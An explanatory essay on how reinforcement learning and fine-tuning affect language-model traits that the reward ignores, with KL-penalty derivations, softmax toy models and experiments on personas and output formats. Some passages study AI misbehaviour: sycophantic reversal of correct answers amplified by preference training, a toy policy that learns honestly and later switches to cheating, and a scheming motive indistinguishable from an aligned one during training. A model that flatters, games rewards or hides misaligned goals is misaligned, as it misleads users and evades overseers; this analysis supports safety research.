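# Does heavy training strip away traits that do not serve the task?

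## What counts as a non-task disposition, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers train one by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output does well on some measure. The finished models also have habits that weren't needed to do well on any measure, such as favourite words, likes and dislikes, expressions of joy or distress, and a recognisable character. Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty software, and the model calls bugs "goblins" in its comments. The word doesn't affect whether its repairs pass the tests. If the company then trains the model for much longer, still scoring it only on the tests, the habit might persist, disappear, become more frequent, or stop appearing in the output while the tendency behind it stays in the weights.

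A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. A single mention of a goblin in a comment is chance, but a model has a disposition if it mentions goblins in every third bug report, whoever the user and whatever the programming language. It is a *non-task disposition* if the training tasks do not require it and the developers did not mean those tasks to teach it. The second condition is needed because companies also shape personality on purpose. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, calls this character training and gives the example of Anthropic, which began training for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness with its Claude 3 models. Curiosity is the task during that training, but it becomes a non-task disposition if the company later trains the same model on algebra.

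*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly and for how long training pushes a model toward higher reward or lower loss. A loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text, and a reward is a score for something the model produced. Developers can raise the pressure by running more steps or making each step larger. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. They first ran the last training stage of their largest reasoning model for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300. Performance was still rising when they stopped for lack of computing power.

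### Neutral, costly and accidentally rewarded traits

The effect of heavy training on a trait presumably depends on how the trait affects the score, and discussions of "useless" traits tend to conflate three different cases.

Some traits are *reward-neutral*, meaning they make no difference to the reward on the training tasks. The goblins are neutral by stipulation. A likely real example is the joy that Claude models express after finishing a hard piece of debugging, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model*. They say they know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage it. This doesn't establish that the trait had no effect on reward, because a human or automatic judge somewhere in the process may have slightly preferred a cheerful sign-off.

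Other traits reduce the reward a model earns in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and Marks and colleagues note that its reasoning and decisions seem to be worse when it does. If the panic causes the bad play, any training that rewards good play discourages the panic. But the evidence is only an association, and a losing position could cause both the panic and the bad play.

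Training can also reward traits by accident. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when the user pushes back. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of this behaviour in test conversations rose from 12% to 32% after a stage of training on pairs of responses, one labelled better and one worse. The pairs contained no open examples of the behaviour, and only 11 conversations, 0.004% of the data, had a user correcting a fact. But in about half of the pairs, the "better" response came from a large model that gives way 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the "worse" one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the labels were swapped. Someone reading the data example by example would have wrongly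 concluded that the training neither rewarded nor penalised the trait. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar accident, tracing a real case of models mentioning goblins to a reward meant for a playful personality.

A trait is neutral only relative to a particular set of training tasks. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested one model under a range of *personas*, which are characters with traits and preferences that a language model can enact. The personas included science experts and people with various jobs or levels of schooling. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the choice of persona made little difference: the model solved 81.1% under the worst and 84.9% under the best. On MATH500, which is harder, it solved 28.6% under the worst and 46.0% under the best. A developer could reasonably call persona neutral when training only on the easy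 problems, but not when training on the hard ones. The goblins likewise stop being neutral once a reviewer grades the comments for clarity, or once a search tool looks for the word "bug".

### Four outcomes, and how to tell them apart

Training can remove a disposition, leaving the model in the same state as one that never had it. It can also preserve the disposition at its old strength, amplify it, or suppress it, so that the behaviour stops but the mechanism behind it remains. Four measurements help distinguish these outcomes: behaviour on the training tasks, behaviour *off-distribution* (in situations unlike those seen in training), the model's internal activity, and the amount of new training needed to bring the trait back.

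| Outcome | On the training tasks | Off-distribution | Internal activity | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | absent | absent | no trace | as slow as in a model that never had it |
| Preserved | as before | as before | as before | nothing to relearn |
| Amplified | stronger | usually stronger | usually stronger | nothing to relearn |
| Suppressed but present | rare or absent | may reappear | trace remains | fast |

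Counting behaviour is the simplest of these and is enough to establish preservation or amplification. Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 factual questions, challenged each correct answer in 11 ways and counted the reversals. They found that Olmo 3's preference training amplified sycophantic agreement, while the reinforcement learning that followed left it roughly unchanged. A count of zero is harder to interpret because the behaviour may have been suppressed rather than removed. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless later training could erase a behaviour that earlier training had installed while leaving the model's capability intact, but showing that the behaviour was removed requires looking beyond the model's output.

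A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks a character trait. As Lambert explains, researchers prompt the model both to show the trait and to avoid it, record the activity at a chosen layer, and subtract the average for avoiding the trait from the average for showing it. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activity while the model is in use strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. A related tool, the linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to identify some fact from the model's internal activity.

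Relearning tests measure how quickly a trait returns when a model is retrained. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model edited to stop reproducing a memorised secret. A single training step on the secret restored it, while the unedited model needed two, and a probe could read the secret perfectly even before that retraining. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests suppressed bad behaviour the same way, retraining each model on the data that originally taught the behaviour and saving copies along the way to measure how much has returned. Separate runs use harmless reasoning data, because ordinary further training might also bring the behaviour back.

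*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested these instruments on small models that were known either to contain certain facts or to lack them. One group learned the birth cities of invented people and was then trained to stop giving them, with its lower layers frozen so that the facts had to remain in the model. The other group never learned the cities. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models' behaviour distinguished the two groups little better than guessing, with scores between 0.51 and 0.58. Probes, relearning speed and a method that reads predictions from the middle layers scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

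Kaleem then applied the same tests to two standard methods for making models forget. The probes found no more trace of the cities than in a model that had never learned them, yet the models relearned them much faster than such a model does. Finding nothing with a probe is therefore poor evidence of removal by itself. The output probabilities also showed a sign of suppression, because the models that had unlearned a city rated it far *less* likely than a model with no knowledge of the person did. These experiments tested facts in models of at most 600 million parameters, and a disposition may well behave differently. Still, a similar check for goblins would be to see whether a model avoids the word even when the user is writing about folklore. If it does, it has probably learned to suppress the word.

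Suppression can also turn into removal if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before 100 steps. Its internal handling of French decayed only later, and until then a little French text brought the language straight back. In a companion experiment with an artificial grammar, the time to suppress a behaviour scaled with the inverse of the step size, and the time to lose the underlying representation scaled with the inverse square. This would be expected if suppression follows a consistent push and the loss of the representation is accumulated random drift. Whether a trait appears suppressed or removed can therefore depend on when the model is tested. However, French was not reward-neutral in the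 first experiment, because every English sentence in the data made French less likely at that point in the text.

### What each stage of training scores

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Style matters as much as content, because a writer's moods and pet phrases help to predict the next word. Truth and usefulness affect the loss only so far as they make text more predictable. Nothing in the loss specifies one character as the model's own. Marks and colleagues compare the pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. Developers sometimes use *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), which adds generated documents that describe how an AI behaves, in the same format as pretraining text.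 SDF changes what the model predicts about AI systems without demonstrating the behaviour in conversation.

Everything after pretraining is *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The model is again scored on each token, so it is also trained to reproduce any mannerisms in the examples. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples, most of them written by two other AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. SFT does not score the model's own attempts, and it does not directly train the model for situations the examples don't cover.

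In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. One source of scores is a *reward model*, which developers train to score responses in place of a human judge. It rates the response as a whole, so tone, length and flattery can all affect the score. Whatever the reward model does not respond to goes unscored, even if the developers care about it. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) puts it, bypasses the reward-model loop. DPO scores the contrast within each pair, which is how the model became sycophantic.

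*RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check of the final answer, such as whether a number matches or code passes its tests. In Oh and colleagues' formal description, the check depends only on the answer, so the steps leading to it and the writing style affect the reward only by changing the chance of a correct answer. If a model makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and all eight pass, an attempt that mentions goblins gets the same reward as the seven that don't. The Olmo 3 procedure discards such groups because the model can't learn from them without a difference in reward. Real RL stages seldom rely only on such checks. Olmo 3's also covers general chat, where another language model scores the responses and style can affect the reward directly.

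Many RL set-ups include a *KL penalty*, a term in the training objective that penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, usually its behaviour after SFT. The penalty grows as the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs drift from the original ones, and it applies to vocabulary and tone as much as to answers. The RL stage of Olmo 3 has no such penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which removing the penalty made training collapse, but those models started from scratch. They had no earlier assistant to stay close to, so the penalty tied them to a recent copy of themselves.

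There are two rival expectations about what heavier training does to traits the task does not need. One is that enough optimisation pressure removes all of them, and the other is that training leaves unchanged any trait it does not score.

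## What the mathematics predicts for a trait the reward ignores

In mathematical models of RL, a trait never disappears merely because it is useless. If the training objective includes a KL penalty, a trait that the reward ignores should end up about as common as it began. Without the penalty, the standard training rule makes the more common of two equally rewarded variants even more common, so a neutral trait can spread or die out depending on how common it was at the start.

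### With a KL penalty, neutral traits keep their share

RL with a KL penalty of weight β looks for the policy π (the model's probabilities for its possible responses) with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and KL(π, π₀) is the sum of π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over all responses y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

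R(y) − β (ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

This rearranges to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β).

The best policy is thus the old one, reweighted by reward. With a pass-or-fail check, R is 1 or 0, so the new policy multiplies the probability of each passing response by e^(1/β), leaves the failing ones unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The ratio between the probabilities of two passing responses stays the same, even if only one of them mentions goblins.

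Oh and colleagues extend this from single responses to styles, to explain why RLVR made models less sensitive to assigned personas. They suppose that the model first settles on a style s, meaning its tone, vocabulary and formatting, and then reasons in that style. Let μ(s) be the starting model's success rate in style s on the problem at hand. A fraction μ(s) of the style's probability gains the factor e^(1/β) and the rest keeps a factor of 1, so

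new share of s ∝ old share of s × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) μ(s)].

If two styles succeed equally often, their brackets are equal and their ratio doesn't change. This is true for every β, so weakening the penalty to push harder for reward doesn't change the ratio either. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't separate style from reasoning this cleanly.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a model is chatty half the time and terse half the time. It solves a certain problem in 60% of its chatty attempts and 50% of its terse ones. Since e^10 is about 22,026, the brackets come to about 13,216 and 11,014, and the shares move to 54.5% chatty and 45.5% terse. Training to this optimum raises the overall success rate from 55% to 99.996% but increases the chatty share by only 4.5 percentage points.

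The shift is small because this kind of training can at most discard every failed attempt. The passing attempts keep their old proportions, and 60 of every 110 (54.5%) are chatty. On any one problem, the ratio between two styles can therefore grow by at most the ratio of their success rates, which is 1.2 here. Lowering β only brings the result closer to that limit. A second round that starts from the first round's result doesn't exceed it either, because two rounds are equivalent to one round with β halved. Only a style that never succeeds loses its entire share as β approaches zero.

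This limit assumes that training can learn to pick out the successful attempts within each style. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, instead analyse problem-solving strategies that each have a fixed reward, so a model can only increase its reward by switching strategy. A strategy's new share is then proportional to its old share times e^(μ/β). In the example, the chatty style would reach 73%, or over 99.99% with β at 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a fixed KL penalty, one strategy can almost completely replace the others whenever the gap in reward is large enough relative to β. Real models probably fall between the two analyses, since they improve within a style but not perfectly. For a neutral trait the gap is zero, and its share stays the same under both analyses.

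Small differences in success could still accumulate over many problems, under two conditions. First, the preference for chattiness would have to carry over from one problem to the next, because the formula treats each problem separately. Second, the reference policy would have to move. If it stays fixed, the penalty applies again on every problem, and a preference common to all of them shifts only by the geometric average of the separate factors. But some developers use a recent copy of the model as the reference, as in the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization*, and then each new problem can multiply the odds again. With a factor of 1.2 every time, the probability of the chatty style would rise from 50% to 86% after ten problems and 99% after 25. In practice the factor would shrink toward 1 as the model learned to succeed in both styles, and for a neutral trait it is exactly 1 from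 the start.

### Without a penalty, the commoner variant gains

Some RL runs, including Olmo 3's, have no KL penalty, so their objective doesn't determine what happens to a neutral trait. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any mixture of correct responses earns full reward. A model that mentions goblins in every correct repair is therefore as optimal as one that never mentions them, and the outcome depends on the path training takes.

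The AI safety group Geodesic published a toy model of that path in 2026. A policy chooses among a few actions. Each action i has an adjustable number θ_i, called a logit, and the action's probability π_i is e^(θ_i) divided by the sum of those terms over all the actions. (This way of turning numbers into probabilities is called softmax.) Policy-gradient training moves the logits in whatever direction raises the average reward r̄ fastest, which works out to

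change in θ_i = step size × π_i (r_i − r̄).

An action's logit therefore depends on how much better than average the action is and how often the policy already takes it. The second factor makes the logits of popular actions grow faster.

Suppose the software-repair model passes the tests with a goblin comment 30% of the time, passes with a plain comment 20% of the time, and fails the other 50%. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the model's average reward is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first updates are 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.15 for goblin comments, 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10 for plain comments and 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 for failure. The probabilities become about 36%, 23% and 41%. Both kinds of passing repair become more common, but the ratio of goblin comments to plain comments rises from 1.5 to 1.58.

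It is easy to prove that this ratio keeps rising when the steps are very small. The logarithm of π₁/π₂ is θ₁ − θ₂. If both actions earn the top reward r*, this difference changes at the rate

(π₁ − π₂)(r* − r̄).

The first factor is positive as long as action 1 is more likely, and the second is positive as long as the policy sometimes fails. The gap between the logits therefore widens, which keeps action 1 more likely and so keeps the gap widening.

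To see whether the leader takes over completely, let u_i = e^(−θ_i), and let Z be the sum of e^(θ_i) over all actions. Then u_i changes at the rate −(r_i − r̄)/Z, which is the same for any two actions with the same reward, so u₁ − u₂ stays constant throughout training. The ratio π₁/π₂ equals u₂/u₁. If u₁ approaches zero, u₂ approaches a positive constant, so the ratio grows without limit and the leader takes over completely.

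*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) uses these coordinates but leaves open whether u₁ reaches zero. A second conserved quantity shows that it does, but only in the limit. The updates to the logits sum to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant, and so does the product of all the u's. The paper proves that u grows without bound for every action with less than the top reward, so the product of the top-reward actions' u's must shrink toward zero. Only the leader's u can approach zero, because every other top-reward action's u stays a fixed distance above it. The leader's probability therefore approaches 100%.

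Training takes a long time to approach the limit. Solving the equations for the software-repair example gives the trajectory below, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Time | Passes with goblins | Passes with plain comment | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 15 | 69% | 26% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 80% | 19% | 1.3% |
| 290 | 90% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1,100 | 95% | 5% | 0.05% |
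| 36,000 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |

Most of the change happens while the model is still learning the task. The drift comes from the comparison with failed attempts, so it slows as failures become rare. Going from 90% to 99% takes over a hundred times as long as reaching 90%. In this mathematical model, a minority habit could easily survive a realistic training run, even though the theorem implies that it eventually vanishes.

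Geodesic credits Barzdukas and colleagues with the first proof that the ratio always rises, but Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) had published the underlying formula six months earlier, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, and noted that it applies to equal rewards. Two of Sinha and colleagues' claims are too strong. They describe the ratio's growth as exponential, but in the example it grows roughly as the square root of time, because the advantage over the average shrinks along with the failures. They also say that probability concentrates in this way under any optimisation algorithm, but Barzdukas and colleagues give natural gradient ascent as a counterexample. Natural gradient ascent measures step size by the change in probabilities instead of logits. It raises the logits of equally rewarded actions by the same amount and so preserves the ratio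 of their probabilities, as the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory does.

### A slightly costly trait can spread before it shrinks

Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that any action with less than the top reward eventually disappears. This is the toy model's best support for the idea that heavy training strips traits away, but it applies only to traits that reduce the reward, and they can take a long time to disappear.

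Suppose a repair with a goblin comment earns 0.99 instead of 1, perhaps because the comment occasionally breaks something. With the same starting probabilities, the first updates are +0.148 for goblin comments and +0.101 for plain ones, so the worse variant gains faster at first. Goblin comments peak at about 78% of attempts around time 120, when fewer than 1% of attempts fail. The average reward is only then close enough to 0.99 for the 0.01 penalty to matter more than the head start. By time 560 goblin comments are down to half of the attempts and still declining.

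A developer who stopped at time 120 would see a nearly perfect success rate, and training would seem to have amplified the habit. After five times as much training, it would seem to have weakened the habit instead. Geodesic simulates a more worrying version, in which honest attempts solve 80% of the tasks and cheating always earns full reward. If cheating starts out rare, the policy first learns to work honestly and later switches to cheating.

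### Chance decides between evenly matched variants

The equations so far average over every possible attempt. Actual training samples a group of attempts at each problem and computes its updates from them. In the version that Geodesic simulates, an action's logit changes in proportion to the action's share of the group times its reward minus the group's average reward.

Suppose comments with goblins and plain comments are equally likely, and six of eight attempts pass, four with goblins and two without. The group average is 0.75. The goblin logit gains 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and the plain logit gains 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Goblins did not help the attempts pass, but they are now slightly more likely to appear in the next group. Six passing attempts split evenly only 31% of the time, so one kind of comment is likely to take the lead almost immediately, and that lead tends to grow.

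Lochab and colleagues checked this on a small artificial policy with three correct outputs, using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. When all the outputs began equally likely, training settled on one correct output, and chance in the early samples determined which one. Geodesic ran simulations in which two top-reward actions began equally likely. The final mixture of the two varied widely between runs, and it varied more with small groups and large steps.

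The spread is wider because each update has a random part, whose variance is proportional to the step size squared divided by the group size. The number of steps needed for the same amount of learning is inversely proportional to the step size, so the total variance is proportional to the step size divided by the group size. Doubling the group size and halving the step size cuts the total variance to about a quarter. In principle, two developers could train the same model on the same tasks and produce models with opposite habits.

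Training may also not sample rare variants at all. A variant with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of such variants irreversible. That seems too strong, because a variant still gets credit when it appears in a passing attempt, but recovery would be slow.

### Motives that act alike in training

The same reasoning applies to differences that don't show in behaviour during training. Geodesic considers a policy that is a mixture of three motives. With an aligned motive, the policy usually completes the task, both in training and elsewhere. With a misaligned motive, it completes the task equally often in training but usually fails elsewhere. The third motive is ineffective everywhere. Training adjusts only the weights of the three motives.

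Each motive's success depends on the average reward of the actions it leads to. The aligned and misaligned motives earn the same average in training, so they behave exactly like the goblin repair and the plain one. If the aligned motive starts at 30% and the misaligned one at 20%, the table above shows the aligned motive winning, and swapping the starting shares makes the misaligned motive win. The success rate on the training tasks follows the same curve in both cases, so a developer could not use it to tell them apart, and the difference appears only on inputs outside the training distribution.

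The prediction depends on the two motives earning exactly the same reward. Geodesic mentions a reason to doubt this, which is that a scheming motive would occasionally lead to defection during training too, and so would earn slightly less reward than an honest one. The honest motive could then overtake the scheming one even after starting behind it, but the goblins that earned 0.99 suggest that this could take a lot of training.

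### Barzdukas and colleagues' test on language models

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that behave like these mixtures and trained them with RL. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and multiple-choice science questions, each labelled A or B. They first fine-tuned the model on 1,500 transcripts of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each character begins by giving its name. Afterwards, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest.

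The RL stage used only questions labelled A and rewarded only correct answers. Over five runs, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the underlying questions were the same. Training on label B instead led the model to answer as Bob and reversed the pattern. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other.

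The result also held in a control experiment without labels, where Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, while Bob did the opposite. RL on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on the science questions from 37% to zero. The result held again in a mixture of 20 characters, each of which answered under three of six labels. RL on three labels selected the only character that answered under all three.

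These experiments show that RL can change which character a model expresses without destroying the abilities of the others. They don't test what happens between equally rewarded variants, because Bob's refusals earned no reward under label A.

In another variation, closer to a question of style, the researchers trained a newer Gemma model to reason in either English or Chinese. English reasoning led to correct answers under label A and refusals under label B, and Chinese reasoning did the reverse. They then ran RL on label B with a KL penalty of β = 0.04, rewarding only the final answer. Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% of attempts under label B and from 40% to 95% under label A, which the RL stage never used. Accuracy under label A fell from 55% to 11%. A style that training favoured on one set of questions therefore carried over to another, which is one of the two conditions for small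 differences to accumulate.

The style filter fits the label-B figure surprisingly well. Before RL, 42% of the reasoning on label B was in Chinese, which succeeded 88% of the time, and 58% was in English, which succeeded at most 2% of the time. The formula predicts a 97% share for Chinese after training, which matches the observed rate. Part of this match is probably luck, since the formula also predicts nearly perfect accuracy and the model reached only 87%.

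An experiment with questions labelled by year comes closest to testing equally rewarded variants. The fine-tuning data contained three characters, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the data. The first RL stage used only questions labelled 2025, on which the 2025 and 2026 characters earn the same reward. Afterwards the 2025 character accounted for 81% of answers, leaving at most 19% for the 2026 character. The ratio between them rose from 3 to 1 in the data to at least about 4.3 to 1, in the direction the theory predicts.

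This is weak evidence, though. According to the appendix, the characters' shares were measured by always taking the model's most likely next token, which exaggerates any lead. The minority character also survived, and a second RL stage on questions labelled 2026 raised its share to 96%. The model did not learn in either stage to answer questions labelled 2027, which all three characters refused.

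### What the toy models leave out

In the toy model every action has its own logit. A language model produces all its responses from the same weights, so training on one response changes the probability of others. Huang and colleagues express this with a formula. Let U_i be the gradient of the log-probability of response i with respect to the model's weights. A small update on response j then changes the log-probability of response i by approximately

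step size × advantage of j × (U_i · U_j).

If the product of two responses' gradients is positive, rewarding one response makes the other more likely. In measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's correct solutions to maths problems, solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which were weakly or negatively linked. A neutral trait could therefore spread because it shares weights with something useful. If goblin comments tend to accompany careful debugging, rewarding careful debugging may produce more of these comments, even where they don't affect the result.

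Sharing weights should also make chance less important. Barzdukas and colleagues' runs used 32 problems per step with eight attempts at each, so a habit that appears across all problems is sampled 256 times per step instead of eight, and chance variation largely averages out. A habit with a frequency of 1% would appear at least once in about 92% of such batches. For a broad disposition, the starting frequency probably matters much more than luck in the first few samples, although chance would affect a habit specific to one kind of problem more.

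When a model trains on many tasks, a trait is unlikely to have exactly zero effect on reward. The effect is averaged over all the tasks, and a word that makes no difference to most repairs may slightly help or hurt in a few. The theorem about equal rewards then describes an early phase of training. The small average difference determines the outcome if training continues long enough, though how long that takes in a language model is unknown.

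Geodesic also notes that its results may depend on the softmax parameterisation and on having only three actions, and it suggests a direct test of the prediction. Researchers would fine-tune a model to call bugs "goblins" in some fraction of its reasoning, run RL that neither rewards nor penalises the word, and measure how its final frequency depends on its initial frequency. With a KL penalty and equal success rates, the frequency should stay about the same. Without the penalty, frequencies above one half should rise and those below it should fall.

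## What answer-only rewards do to style and role-play

Training that scores only the final answer tends to make a model's responses more alike, but it doesn't reliably make them more ordinary, because the style that displaces the others may itself be odd. If the software-repair model came to mention goblins in every comment, its comments would be less varied but more idiosyncratic than before. Evidence that RL narrows a model's output therefore doesn't establish that RL removes quirks.

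### One output format displaces the rest

A model's style is easier to trace to its source when all of its training data is known. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematical text plus up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. GPT-3.5 wrote the TinyGSM solutions, which are Python functions that copy the question into a note at the top. OpenMathInstruct1 solutions also use code but put it between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary prose. The researchers then ran RLVR on the GSM8K problems.

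A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections was writing almost only TinyGSM code before it finished its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose fastest in the same period. But the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end, so the lost variety had probably helped it solve some problems.

Models usually converged on the format in which they were most accurate at the start, even if another was more common. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it converged on TinyGSM's, in which it was more accurate. A second model had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. It began with a similar split and was also more accurate in TinyGSM's format, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1's and ended up less accurate than the first model.

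Model size also affected which format came to dominate. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same three collections, it ended up answering mostly in prose, although prose had been the least common format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. The larger model's final accuracy was higher than the small model's.

Neither the style filter nor the toy model in the previous section predicts that a rarer and less accurate style will become dominant. The toy model treats each action's reward as fixed, and the filter only reweights what the starting model already does. But real models get better at a format as they practise it, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose. The accuracy a format can reach therefore seems to matter more than its initial accuracy. This effect would not favour a goblin comment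 that never affects accuracy.

The training method affects how much variety remains. With PPO, an RL algorithm, raising the KL penalty tenfold let the small model keep some of its prose solutions at about the same accuracy, while removing the penalty barely changed the usual result. With GRPO, TinyGSM took over even under the higher penalty. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the original model on them. After three rounds the model had shifted only mildly toward TinyGSM, roughly as much as the style filter predicts for a single round. Expert iteration selects for correct answers just as RL does, so the scoring rule alone doesn't explain the takeover.

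Few people would answer a question about oranges in the surviving format, which defines a Python function and pastes the question into it. In another run, Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone and tracked smaller features of its output during RL. The model increasingly followed the collection's conventions, and it went from mixing two kinds of quotation mark around the copied question to using one kind consistently. Python treats the two kinds identically, so this trait is about as close to reward-neutral as a real experiment gets. RL made it uniform, as the toy model predicts when the KL penalty is weak or absent. However, the choice of quotation mark may have been linked to something that did affect accuracy.

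These counts show which formats the models used by default. A format that disappears from the default output might still be available on request.

### Role-play after training on answers

Oh and colleagues tested whether models could still change style on request by giving them persona prompts. They used 16 personas, among them a kindergartener and someone "dumb and lazy", and measured the effect on accuracy with a persona stability score:

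stability = accuracy under the worst persona ÷ accuracy under the best persona.

A model that solves 30% of problems as a kindergartener, its worst persona, and 60% as a professor, its best, has a score of 0.5. A score of 1 means the persona makes no difference to accuracy.

Oh and colleagues first compared three families of released models. Qwen3-32B went through RLVR, Gemma3 models had RL with a mixture of reward types, and Llama3 models had no RLVR. On MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.959 and the Llama3 model of the same size scored 0.715. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 scored 0.974 and Gemma3 scored 0.704. They read this as a sign that RLVR makes models less sensitive to personas.

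The comparison has serious confounds. The families differ in their pretraining data and much else, and the smaller Qwen3 models learned by imitating larger ones, without any RLVR. The gap is also smaller between the largest models, with 0.973 for Qwen3-32B against 0.930 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama3. Differences in skill don't explain the whole gap, because the smallest Qwen3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama3 both solve around 45% of the problems under most personas, yet Qwen3 is more stable (0.884 against 0.715). But on AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the largest Llama3 was more stable than Qwen3-32B (0.714 against 0.674).

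Stable accuracy could mean that a model plays every role competently, or that it has stopped playing roles. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama3 the kindergartener prompt on MATH500 and had another language model judge which sounded more like a kindergartener. The judge preferred Llama3 in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3 in 33.0%, and called the rest ties. This is weak evidence that RLVR damages role-play, because Qwen3-32B solves over 80% of these problems, and a model that does so isn't convincing as a kindergartener, however it acquired the skill.

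The controlled experiments are more informative. Oh and colleagues started every run from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama3 model and trained it on GSM8K. Their method, PerMix-RLVR, is ordinary RLVR except that each problem comes with one of 25 personas, such as a Zen master or a conspiracy theorist. The reward still depends only on the answer, and none of these personas appears in the tests. For comparison, they ran SFT on GSM8K's written solutions. They also ran SFT with persona prompts, using either those solutions or versions another model had rewritten in character.

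They measured role-play with PersonaGym, a benchmark in which language models judge how well a model plays an assigned persona. The main measure was consistency, meaning whether the model keeps the identity it was given, and higher scores are better.

| Training | MATH500, worst persona | MATH500, best persona | Stability | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
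| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Persona-mixed RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |
| SFT | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| SFT, persona prompts, plain solutions | 33.0% | 35.3% | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| SFT, persona prompts, solutions in character | 24.8% | 41.2% | 0.591 | 3.31 |

(The stability scores are slightly lower than the ratios of the accuracies beside them, perhaps because the researchers averaged the ratio over several runs.)

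Plain RLVR made the model better at mathematics under every kind of persona but not much more stable. The standard deviation between personas was 3.8 percentage points both before and after training. On easy programming problems, stability fell slightly, from 0.741 to 0.721. SFT scored high on stability mostly because it made the model worse under its best persona, so the stability score is misleading on its own.

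SFT on plain solutions lowered role-play consistency by 0.66 and RLVR lowered it by 0.13, which is evidence against RL being especially damaging to role-play. The difference makes sense because SFT trains the model to reproduce every word of the plain solutions, and none of those words are in character. RLVR discourages an in-character remark only when the attempt containing it fails. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since SFT made three passes over the data and RLVR made one. But SFT on the in-character solutions raised consistency to 3.31, which suggests that the text being imitated matters more than the number of passes.

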